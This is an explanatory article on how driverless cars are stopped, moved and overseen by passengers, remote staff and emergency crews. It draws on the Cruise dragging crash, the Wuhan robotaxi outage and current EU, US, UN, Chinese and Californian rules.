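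| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.2 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.8 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | Its left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
| By 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a fault state, and the car begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having reached 12 km/h with her underneath |

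According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software could respond to a collision by staying where it was or pulling over out of traffic, depending on who was involved, which part of the car they had hit and how severe the impact seemed. At the moment of impact, the laser sensors that tracked objects for this decision could detect only the woman's raised leg. The software classified the collision as a side impact, a less serious event for which the response was to pull over.

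Exponent also found that the map mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane and was allowed to stop there, but the error made the software search for a better place. The car could have travelled up to 100 feet (30 metres). It stopped sooner because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault in the car. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them as a person's.

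Exponent thought the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision. Koopman is more critical, citing a calculation in Exponent's own report that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact. Both agree that an alert human driver would have known they had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

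Koopman proposes that the car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, and not move until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone under the car. Koopman suspects that Cruise's engineers were under pressure to do the opposite. Stranded robotaxis had been drawing heavy criticism in San Francisco, and a car that clears the lane by itself attracts less of it. Waiting half a minute after a collision seems a minor drawback on a street with a 25 mph limit, but would be much harder to defend in a motorway lane.

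Kröger and Brettin note that ISO 23793-1, a standard published the following year, requires human involvement before a car drives on from a minimal risk condition. This rule might not have helped the woman, because the first halt wouldn't necessarily have counted as a minimal risk condition. Cruise's software was still moving the car to a stopping place it classified as acceptable.

### What the remote staff knew

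Nobody was continuously supervising the robotaxi. Cruise's remote staff were contractors in Arizona, and the car sent them a three-second video within seconds of the impact. According to notes that a Cruise employee took in interviews the following week, one contractor saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". The law firm Quinn Emanuel couldn't confirm these accounts, because one of the two contractors declined an interview and the other didn't reply. The accounts also conflict with a message in which Cruise's chief operating officer relayed that the car had moved before the remote staff connected. Luu quotes the message in notes summarising the law firm's report.

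According to Koopman's timeline, the staff connected no more than five seconds after the impact, and the car came to rest about four seconds later. To intervene, they would have had to interpret slightly delayed images of a crash at night and order a stop almost immediately. A faster connection would have helped little, but they could have made a difference if the car had waited for them before moving.

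They could also have called for help. A bystander's call reached the emergency services at 9:31 pm, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever called. When rescuers arrived, they used the car's link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still. Firefighters then freed the woman with heavy rescue tools.

Cruise's incident team first classified the crash as minor and raised it to the most serious category about two hours later. The first known internal message about the dragging came at 3:45 am, when an engineering director posted what the remote assistance data appeared to show. If the interview notes are right, the contractors had seen or heard the essential facts more than six hours earlier.

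By the morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise played or tried to play the full video, sometimes over a bad connection, but didn't mention the dragging. It also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, and later paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

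In November Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. The company said the new version would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that with the old version, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car, but a large fleet could drive 10 million miles in weeks.

### The night Wuhan's robotaxis stopped

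Cruise's car should have stayed where it was, but Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis caused a problem in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 by staying stopped in the road. Police began receiving reports of the stopped cars at about 9 pm.

After a robotaxi outage in Wuhan, China, left passengers stranded in moving traffic, police reported no injuries and blamed a "system malfunction" in their preliminary findings (Los Angeles Times, *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*). A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars had stopped. The officer said the doors could be opened, but some passengers didn't want to get out into heavy traffic and called the police instead (The Standard, carrying a Reuters report).

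Riders' experiences depended on where their cars had stopped. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), one rider said that the car turned a corner and halted, and that the screen showed a message saying staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the rider pressed the SOS button. Customer service answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the rider opened the door and left. Other riders were stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road without traffic lights. Vehicles were passing on both sides, so an unlocked door was little use to them. Local media reported that some people spent nearly two hours in their cars.

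A more detailed press commentary published 100 days later, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. It also reports several rear-end collisions and says that neither the SOS button nor the phone on the rear screen brought effective help to people stuck on the elevated roads.

The customer service agent mentioned a network fault, which fits this explanation, but at least one SOS call got through, so the cars can't all have lost every connection. Baidu hadn't published a cause by early September. If lost communication was the cause, the cars' sensors and brakes were presumably still working, and many could have driven to an exit before stopping. A draft Chinese standard would require cars to cope by themselves when the connection fails.

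Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day. In August, riders could again book cars in some outlying districts, away from the busiest streets. Rides were available in the economic development zone, but people in Caidian district waited a long time without getting a car. The app's updated terms, according to FintecDaily, list network faults and lost communication among the risks that riders accept when they order, but accepting the terms would not protect a rider whose car stopped in the middle lane of a ring road.

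### One stopped car or a hundred

Stopping can be safe for one car but unsafe when a whole fleet does it at once. Traffic can flow around a single robotaxi, and a recovery crew can reach it. When a hundred stop together, they block the recovery crews and each other, and they may all need the same few remote helpers, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout.

Testing cars one at a time can easily miss the danger of many cars stopping at once. Suppose a city has 500 robotaxis, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of an unplanned stop on any day. If the cars fail independently, one is stranded every ten days on average. Suppose instead that a shared server fails once in 5,000 days on average and stops every car. Each car still stops as often as before, but all 500 are stranded at the same time.

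Recovery also takes longer when many cars stop at once. If an operator has ten crews and each takes half an hour to collect a car, clearing a hundred stranded cars takes five hours.

Even a small group of stopped robotaxis can block a neighbourhood's streets. *When Stopping Fails* records that in 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and couldn't move. In Austin, several robotaxis each pulled over as a precaution in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

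Pulling over is only a partial solution because, as Kröger and Brettin point out, the shoulder may not have room for several cars. They also mention research on coordinated stops, in which cars communicate to determine where each one goes. That could work well in bad weather, but not if the cars have stopped because they can't communicate. For that case, each car needs a plan it can carry out alone, such as driving on to the next exit at reduced speed. The plans should probably differ from car to car, or a hundred robotaxis may head for the same exit.

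### Why train drivers can delay the emergency brake

Railways have faced a similar problem for decades. In November 1972 a fire broke out in the dining car of a Japanese night train in the Hokuriku Tunnel, which is nearly 14 kilometres long. The crew stopped the train, as the rules then required, and 30 people died. Japan's national railway later changed its rules so that a train on fire in a tunnel would keep going until it was out.

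A passenger who pulls the emergency handle could cause the same kind of stop, so on many modern trains the handle alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes directly. The driver can then delay braking until the train reaches a place where people can get out and rescuers can get in. Under European rules, the train brakes automatically if the driver doesn't acknowledge the alarm within about ten seconds, for example because they are ill or distracted. The handle applies the brakes at once when the train is at a platform, where stopping is safe.

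A robotaxi could follow the same rule without a driver, since its map shows where the tunnels and bridges are. But it needs a shorter limit on how long it keeps driving, because people in a burning car can't move away from the fire as train passengers often can by changing carriages. At 80 km/h, a car takes 45 seconds to drive a kilometre to the end of a tunnel, which might be bearable, but seven and a half minutes to drive ten. In a long tunnel, it would do better to stop at the next emergency exit.

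### Should passengers be able to order the car to move?

Delaying a stop doesn't help passengers whose car is already stationary. *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* describes several situations in which they might want it to drive on. Someone may be threatening them at a traffic light, or they may suspect that the police officer who pulled them over is an impostor. A car programmed to avoid heavy smoke may not drive them out of a town that is about to burn. In each case, a human driver can risk driving on and answer for the consequences, but a robotaxi passenger doesn't have that choice.

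How much a "go" command would help depends on why the car isn't moving.

| Situation | Why the car is stationary | What a command to go could do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassers stand in front | It detects people in its path | Very little, unless it may drive at people | Killing someone |
| An attacker is at the door at a red light | It is obeying the signal | Let it leave if the junction is clear | A collision with crossing traffic |
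| A suspected fake police stop | It is obeying the officer | Let it drive slowly to a busier place | Fleeing from real police |
| A wildfire is approaching | Smoke is outside its operating limits | Let it drive with poorer vision | A crash in the smoke |
| It has stopped on rail tracks | A fault, a queue or confusion | Move it off the tracks | Driving into whatever confused it |

The command is least useful against harassment, which is probably the most common of these problems. People have trapped riders by standing in front of a robotaxi, relying on it not to run them over, and no company could sensibly remove that protection. The car might be able to get away by reversing or steering around them if there is space.

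The case against stopping is strongest on a level crossing. A train travelling at 100 km/h covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. A car that accelerates gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs just over 3 seconds to move 10 metres and clear the track. Waiting for a remote helper could use up most of those 18 seconds. An able-bodied passenger should usually get out and run, but someone who uses a wheelchair may depend on the car to move.

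The main argument against such a command is that a simple, predictable stop is much easier to test. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets out a framework for emergency stopping manoeuvres, but its test procedures cover only the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop in the lane (iTeh's *ISO 23793-1:2024*). The part on stopping at the roadside was still a draft when Kröger and Brettin wrote. A tester can check whether a car brakes smoothly and stays in its lane, but would find it much harder to check that the car will behave acceptably whenever a frightened passenger tells it to go, because that could happen almost anywhere.

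A stop is also harder to abuse than a "go" command. A passenger could use "go" to escape after a robbery or to leave a real police stop, and a drunk passenger might use it out of impatience. Officials have already complained that a driverless car drove away from officers during a stop, with no such command involved. Harassers do exploit predictable stopping, but they can delay a car without making it dangerous to everyone nearby.

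Kröger and Brettin expect even trained operators to make mistakes when they decide whether a stranded car should move, and a passenger would have less information and no training. That seems a good reason to limit a passenger's command to move the car rather than to reject it. A passenger could ask the car to leave a place that its map marks as dangerous, such as a level crossing, at walking pace and with its collision checks still active. To escape a wildfire or someone suspected of posing as an officer, the car would have to break a rule or exceed its limits, so a person at the company could approve the move. After a collision, the command should stay locked until someone has checked that nobody is under the car.

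## What powers to stop or move the car does the law require?

EU law requires a driverless car to give its riders a way to request a stop. US federal law does not, and the regulator's latest proposal would let manufacturers decide. Remote staff and emergency crews have clearer powers in some places, though several of the rules had not taken effect by December 2026. None of these rules requires a company to let passengers order a stopped car to move.

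These powers come from two kinds of law. Vehicle rules cover what manufacturers must build into a car. In the EU, an authority must approve each type of car before it goes on sale, while US manufacturers certify their own cars and NHTSA checks them afterwards. Operating rules, such as California's, cover what a company must do once its cars are on the road, for example how quickly its staff must answer a call from the police.

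### Can riders insist on a stop control?

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a fully automated vehicle to give its occupants "means to request a minimal risk manoeuvre", the sequence of steering and braking that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. The manufacturer can choose a button, a lever or an item on a screen. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock by themselves when that is safe, and passengers must have a way out once the car is stationary. If the car relies on remote staff, passengers must be able to call them over an audiovisual link.

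The software has to pick the safest possible place to stop and should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. A car braking within that limit from 30 mph would travel at least 56 metres after a rider starts to react, compared with 45 metres under hard braking. The car may brake harder if its own sensors detect a collision risk.

After stopping in a minimal risk condition, a car may set off again once its own checks, a human operator or both confirm that the reason for stopping has gone. The rules therefore allow it to set off without a human confirming this. If a passenger requested the stop because a companion was choking, the software has no obvious way to check that the emergency is over.

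After a collision, the car must aim to stop and then reach a minimal risk condition. It can't resume normal driving until someone or something has confirmed that it is in a safe state. This rule might not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, because Cruise's robotaxi was still heading for a stopping place at the time.

Few cars are subject to these rules so far. The EU's small-series scheme limits a manufacturer to registering 1,500 vehicles of a type each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The approval tests for these systems include overriding the car from outside and from inside, using its driving controls. Robotaxi riders have less power than this, but stopping in a car park is much less likely to cause a crash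 than stopping on a main road.

### The US proposal to drop the brake pedal

US brake standard 135 still requires a foot-operated brake. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed removing this requirement for cars designed never to have a human driver (*Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*). These cars would still have to meet the current stopping distances. An onboard system would have to control the brakes, so a company could not build a car that brakes only on commands from outside.

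NHTSA thinks passengers should have some way to tell the car to stop, but does not propose to require a particular control, as Thubron reports in *Future robotaxis may not need brake pedals under new proposal*. In the proposal, the agency takes "no position at this time" on how a passenger should give the order or how the car should respond. Chemello (2026), in *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes*, notes that the controls could vary by manufacturer, as they already do.

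The test for stopping distance wouldn't fill the gap. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that in a car without pedals, the measurement would start when the automated driving system sends the electronic brake command. If a rider pressed a button and the software spent 20 seconds looking for a place to stop, the test wouldn't count the distance the car travelled in that time. The car would also need a brake warning light visible from every seat, although riders might have no control to use when it came on.

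Passengers given a pedal could press it by accident or on purpose and interfere with the automation, and having one might make them think they can control the car. These are reasonable objections to a pedal, but they apply much less to a button that makes the software carry out a controlled stop.

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) represents the US and Canadian officials who run driver licensing, vehicle registration and traffic enforcement. In its *Comments on Modernization of FMVSS No 135 To Accommodate ADS Equipped Vehicles* (2026), AAMVA urges NHTSA to settle how passengers' stop controls will work with the on-board brakes before it lets manufacturers remove the brake pedal. NHTSA plans to rely on its power to investigate defects and oversee recalls. That lets companies experiment, but NHTSA might learn that a control is confusing only after a passenger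 has failed to stop a car. Basic requirements, such as a recognisable stop control and a maximum response time, would still leave room for different designs.

The pedal requirement remains in force, although Transport Topics' *NHTSA considers ending steering wheel mandate for robotaxis* says the agency recently removed it. Public comments on the proposal were due in late July, and NHTSA then extended the deadline by 30 days. Until the rule is final, a manufacturer that wants to omit required controls generally needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. In July the head of NHTSA said the agency would "absolutely" consider dropping steering wheel requirements too.

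### When the car checks whether the person is fit to drive

People who can drive the car themselves have more power than robotaxi riders. Under UN Regulation 157 on level 3 lane keeping, the driver can override the system at any time, according to the copy published by MarkLines.

A newer UN rule, Regulation 185, covers automated driving systems more broadly. It is part of the first global rules for these systems, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulation was not yet in force in December. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

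Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have already proposed changes to what the law requires when a person asks to take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. They worry that readers could think the text requires the car to start handing over control whenever the user asks. For some systems, they would let the handover begin only if the car determines that the user is available to drive. The car would reduce its steering and braking gradually, and could take back control if the person drove unsafely.

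This reverses the usual arrangement, because the software would be checking the human. It makes sense when a driver has just woken up and grabs the wheel. But the break-even problem applies here too, because a car that wrongly judges an alert driver to be unavailable would prevent them from correcting its mistake.

### What remote staff may do

The EU rules define a "remote intervention operator", who can ask the car to stop or approve a manoeuvre the car proposes while stationary. After a safety stop, the operator can ask the car to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. The operator can never drive the car, so Tesla's remote driving at up to 10 mph would not fit this role.

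The laws differ in whether they give these duties to a person, a company or the car.

| Place | Who or what has the duty | What the law provides for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Remote operator, if the design uses one | Request a stop, approve a manoeuvre, request a slow move | In force |
| Germany | A named role, the technical supervisor | Switch off the automation, approve a manoeuvre, contact passengers after a safety stop | In force since 2021 |
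| UK | A licensed company | Detect and deal with problems during a trip | Act passed in 2024, main licensing scheme still to come |
| California | The company and its remote operators | Keep a link to the car and its passengers, answer emergency officials | In force |
| China | The car | Stop safely at a place that depends on the fault | Binding on new models from July 2027 |

Germany's road traffic law is the most specific about the human role. The technical supervisor must be a natural person but doesn't have to watch the car continuously. If, for example, a parked van blocks the lane and the car can pass it only by breaking a traffic rule, the car has to stop in a safe state and propose a manoeuvre. The supervisor then decides whether to approve it, and so is in the loop for that manoeuvre. The car must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people.

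The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead makes an organisation responsible. When nobody in the car is responsible for driving, a licensed operator has to detect and respond to problems. The advantage is that a frontline helper is less likely to be blamed for a company's decision to employ too few people. The Act leaves most of the detail to later regulations, so it doesn't set how many helpers a fleet needs or how quickly they must reply. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

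California has long required driverless cars to have a communication link that lets a remote operator monitor the car's status and talk to its passengers if something goes wrong. France goes further on qualifications, requiring remote operators to have authorisation and a driving licence for the type of vehicle they assist, and a separate supervisor to check that they follow procedures, according to its transport directorate (DGITM, 2024). US companies' standards for remote staff vary widely, as Markey (2026) complained to NHTSA. AAMVA wants anyone who controls vehicle functions remotely to have a licence.

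The EU rules also require cars to record each request they send to a remote operator and each input they receive in return. US companies refused to give Senator Markey such figures. European authorities should be able to obtain the records where the law gives them access, but the regulation doesn't require companies to publish them.

### When nobody answers

A remote helper can't use their powers if the connection fails, as it seems to have done in Wuhan. According to 凤凰网科技, the final draft of China's mandatory standard, completed in June 2026, required the ADS to handle the problem itself rather than leave it to remote staff if communications became unstable or remote assistance failed.

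China published the standard, GB 44721, on 30 July. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. A level 4 car that can't continue will have to stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. There should therefore be little justification for a car to stop in the middle lane of a ring road if it has lost its connection but can still detect its surroundings and steer. Staff will still be needed, because passengers in a safely parked car may need help.

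UN regulators are considering the same problem. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to clarify that "remote intervention" in the UN regulation means helping with decisions, such as those about manoeuvres, while the ADS keeps driving. In October 2026 the UK suggested possible new requirements for how a car should behave when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive.

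### Does the EU AI Act require a stop button in cars?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a moving car, that would mean a controlled stop rather than a power cut.

However, the article does not directly apply to cars, because the Act exempts AI in vehicles covered by the EU's approval rules from most of its requirements, including this one. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI that performs a safety function. The requirement to give robotaxi riders in the EU a stop control therefore comes from the 2022 vehicle regulation, which predates the AI Act.

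Article 14 does cover some AI on the roads, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of road traffic. A city that used AI to control its traffic lights could need to assign an overseer with the power to halt it. Drivers waiting at the lights would not have that power.

As passed in 2024, the Act set Article 14 to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Under Article 14, overseers should also be aware of automation bias, though awareness alone is unlikely to eliminate it.

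### What police and firefighters can order

California's Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires driverless car companies to run a dedicated phone line for emergency officials. Each car must also have a two-way voice device so that an officer standing next to it can speak to a remote operator. The state's 2026 regulations require companies to answer officials' calls within 30 seconds.

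Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message marking an area that its cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to tell its cars to do so. If a car breaks a traffic law, an officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, because there is no driver to ticket.

A 30-second limit on answering calls would have mattered in the San Francisco blackout, when dispatchers struggled to get through to Waymo. An order to clear the area might also have helped if officials had sent it before the streets jammed. But the two-minute limit covers only directing the cars to leave, not how long they take to get out, and a car stuck in a jam can't leave.

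All these powers depend on the company's staff or software, so they work better on a stationary car than on a moving one. At 65 mph, a car travels almost 900 metres in the 30 seconds that staff have to answer. An officer trying to hold back traffic needs the car itself to recognise and follow directions.

Robotaxis have often failed to do this. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to the companies that some cars were driving through emergency scenes, ignoring flares and traffic cones, and obstructing ambulances, the Los Angeles Times reports. The agency urged the companies to find solutions and planned to meet with them, according to Transport Topics (2026). The letter is not a rule, but NHTSA can use its defect powers against a car that behaves unsafely. At the end of the month it began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on emergency crews and remote assistance.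 The comment period runs until July 2027.

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides across the US but continued to operate on city streets.

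The state used a different kind of stop control with the ban, since it can withdraw permission from an entire fleet without sending a command to any car. This is slower than a brake, but it doesn't depend on the software recognising a police officer. It also let the state restrict the cars where they had failed and leave the city service running.

The new UN rules would require driverless cars to obey officials. Under draft guidance from the UK, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the automated driving system must have strategies to detect and respond to instructions from police and other road-safety officials, such as to pull over, give way, move out of the way or avoid a particular road. These might come through lights, sirens, spoken messages or written signs. Manufacturers could also rely on remote staff or let the official drive the car, though driving it is difficult if it has no steering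 wheel.

### The joystick on the Cybercab's screen

Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a firefighter can't move it the way they would an ordinary car. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026) describes the control used instead, a grey box in the bottom left corner of the touchscreen. Swiping up and down seems to move the car forwards and backwards, and swiping sideways seems to steer it. Other buttons stop the car and sound the horn.

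Emergency crews have to call Tesla's support staff and show a badge before they can move the car with its on-screen joystick. In September 2026, days after the Cybercab service opened in Austin, two riders posted videos of the joystick on their screens, but neither could move the car with it. The lock therefore seems to have worked, although the joystick probably should not have been visible. Both cars may have been in a mode meant for moving them at charging stations.

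A touchscreen may be enough to move an undamaged car a few metres. After a crash, the screen may be broken or without power, and a firefighter in thick gloves may struggle to use it. The call to Tesla also takes time and needs a working phone connection. AAMVA wants NHTSA to preserve manual brakes partly because emergency crews have traditionally relied on such controls. Its argument is strongest when the electronics have failed, but a brake pedal alone would not let a crew steer the car out of the way.

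NHTSA opened an investigation immediately after the Cybercab's Austin launch to find out whether the car is safe enough for road use. The US government doesn't certify cars before they go on sale, though Jalopnik criticises Tesla for starting the service without official safety certification. That leaves the question of whether Tesla itself could properly certify a car without a brake pedal while the federal standard still required one.

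The proposed rule exempts cars from the pedal requirement only if they have no "manually operated driving controls". NHTSA defines these, in essence, as controls that an occupant can use for sustained, real-time steering or speed control. A button that requests a stop doesn't seem to meet this definition, but a joystick inside the car might, even if it is usually locked. If it does, the Cybercab would still need a pedal. NHTSA could avoid this odd result by exempting low-speed controls reserved for emergency crews and maintenance staff.

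### Should every car have the same controls?

Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, wants all companies to use the same procedures for immobilising a car, opening its doors and contacting its remote staff. He told the Los Angeles Times that a firefighter on a four-minute response isn't going to look up which company and type of vehicle they are dealing with. The EU rules don't solve this problem, because they require each manufacturer to write its own instructions for the authorities.

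The objection to a common control is that a criminal who copied its code or radio signal could stop any robotaxi. The EU requires protection against unauthorised access under UN Regulation 155, the international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, but good security can't rule out a stolen password or a dishonest employee.

The harm an outsider could do depends on the command and how many cars it reaches. A stop control on the outside of a car affects one car at a time, and the person using it has to be there. Anyone can already stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, so a standard stop button for emergency crews would add little risk on a city street. A command sent over a network could strand a whole fleet. Having the company check such a command before its cars act on it, as California's arrangement for clearing an area allows, is slower but safer.

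A command to move is more dangerous than a command to stop, because someone could use it to steal the car or abduct the passenger. Showing a badge to a camera is weak protection, because remote staff may not be able to tell whether the badge is real. They could check the officer's identity with the local dispatcher, but that would take longer and might be impossible in a disaster.

A November 2026 Streetsblog commentary argues that authorised people need a reliable way to intervene. It also argues that regulators should know what remote helpers can authorise, how companies log those actions and how quickly they can withdraw the authority. Logging emergency crews' commands in the same way would make misuse easier to trace, but would not stop it as it happened.

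EU rules limit manual driving to 6 km/h where a manufacturer provides it for maintenance or for moving the car after a safety stop. The person driving may stand outside with a remote control, but must be within 10 metres and have a direct view of the car. The car must still detect obstacles and help the person stop before hitting them, unless the system has failed.

A control like this could let a fire crew clear a blocked street without waiting on the phone. At 6 km/h a car takes about six seconds to move 10 metres, and a thief who had to walk beside it would find it hard to get far. Regulators could require the same stop control, door release and contact method in every car, and allow the slow move only with a key issued to emergency services. Some keys would go missing, so each should be traceable and easy to cancel. The keys would also need to work when the network is down, so a stolen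 key might keep working on a car until that car reconnects.
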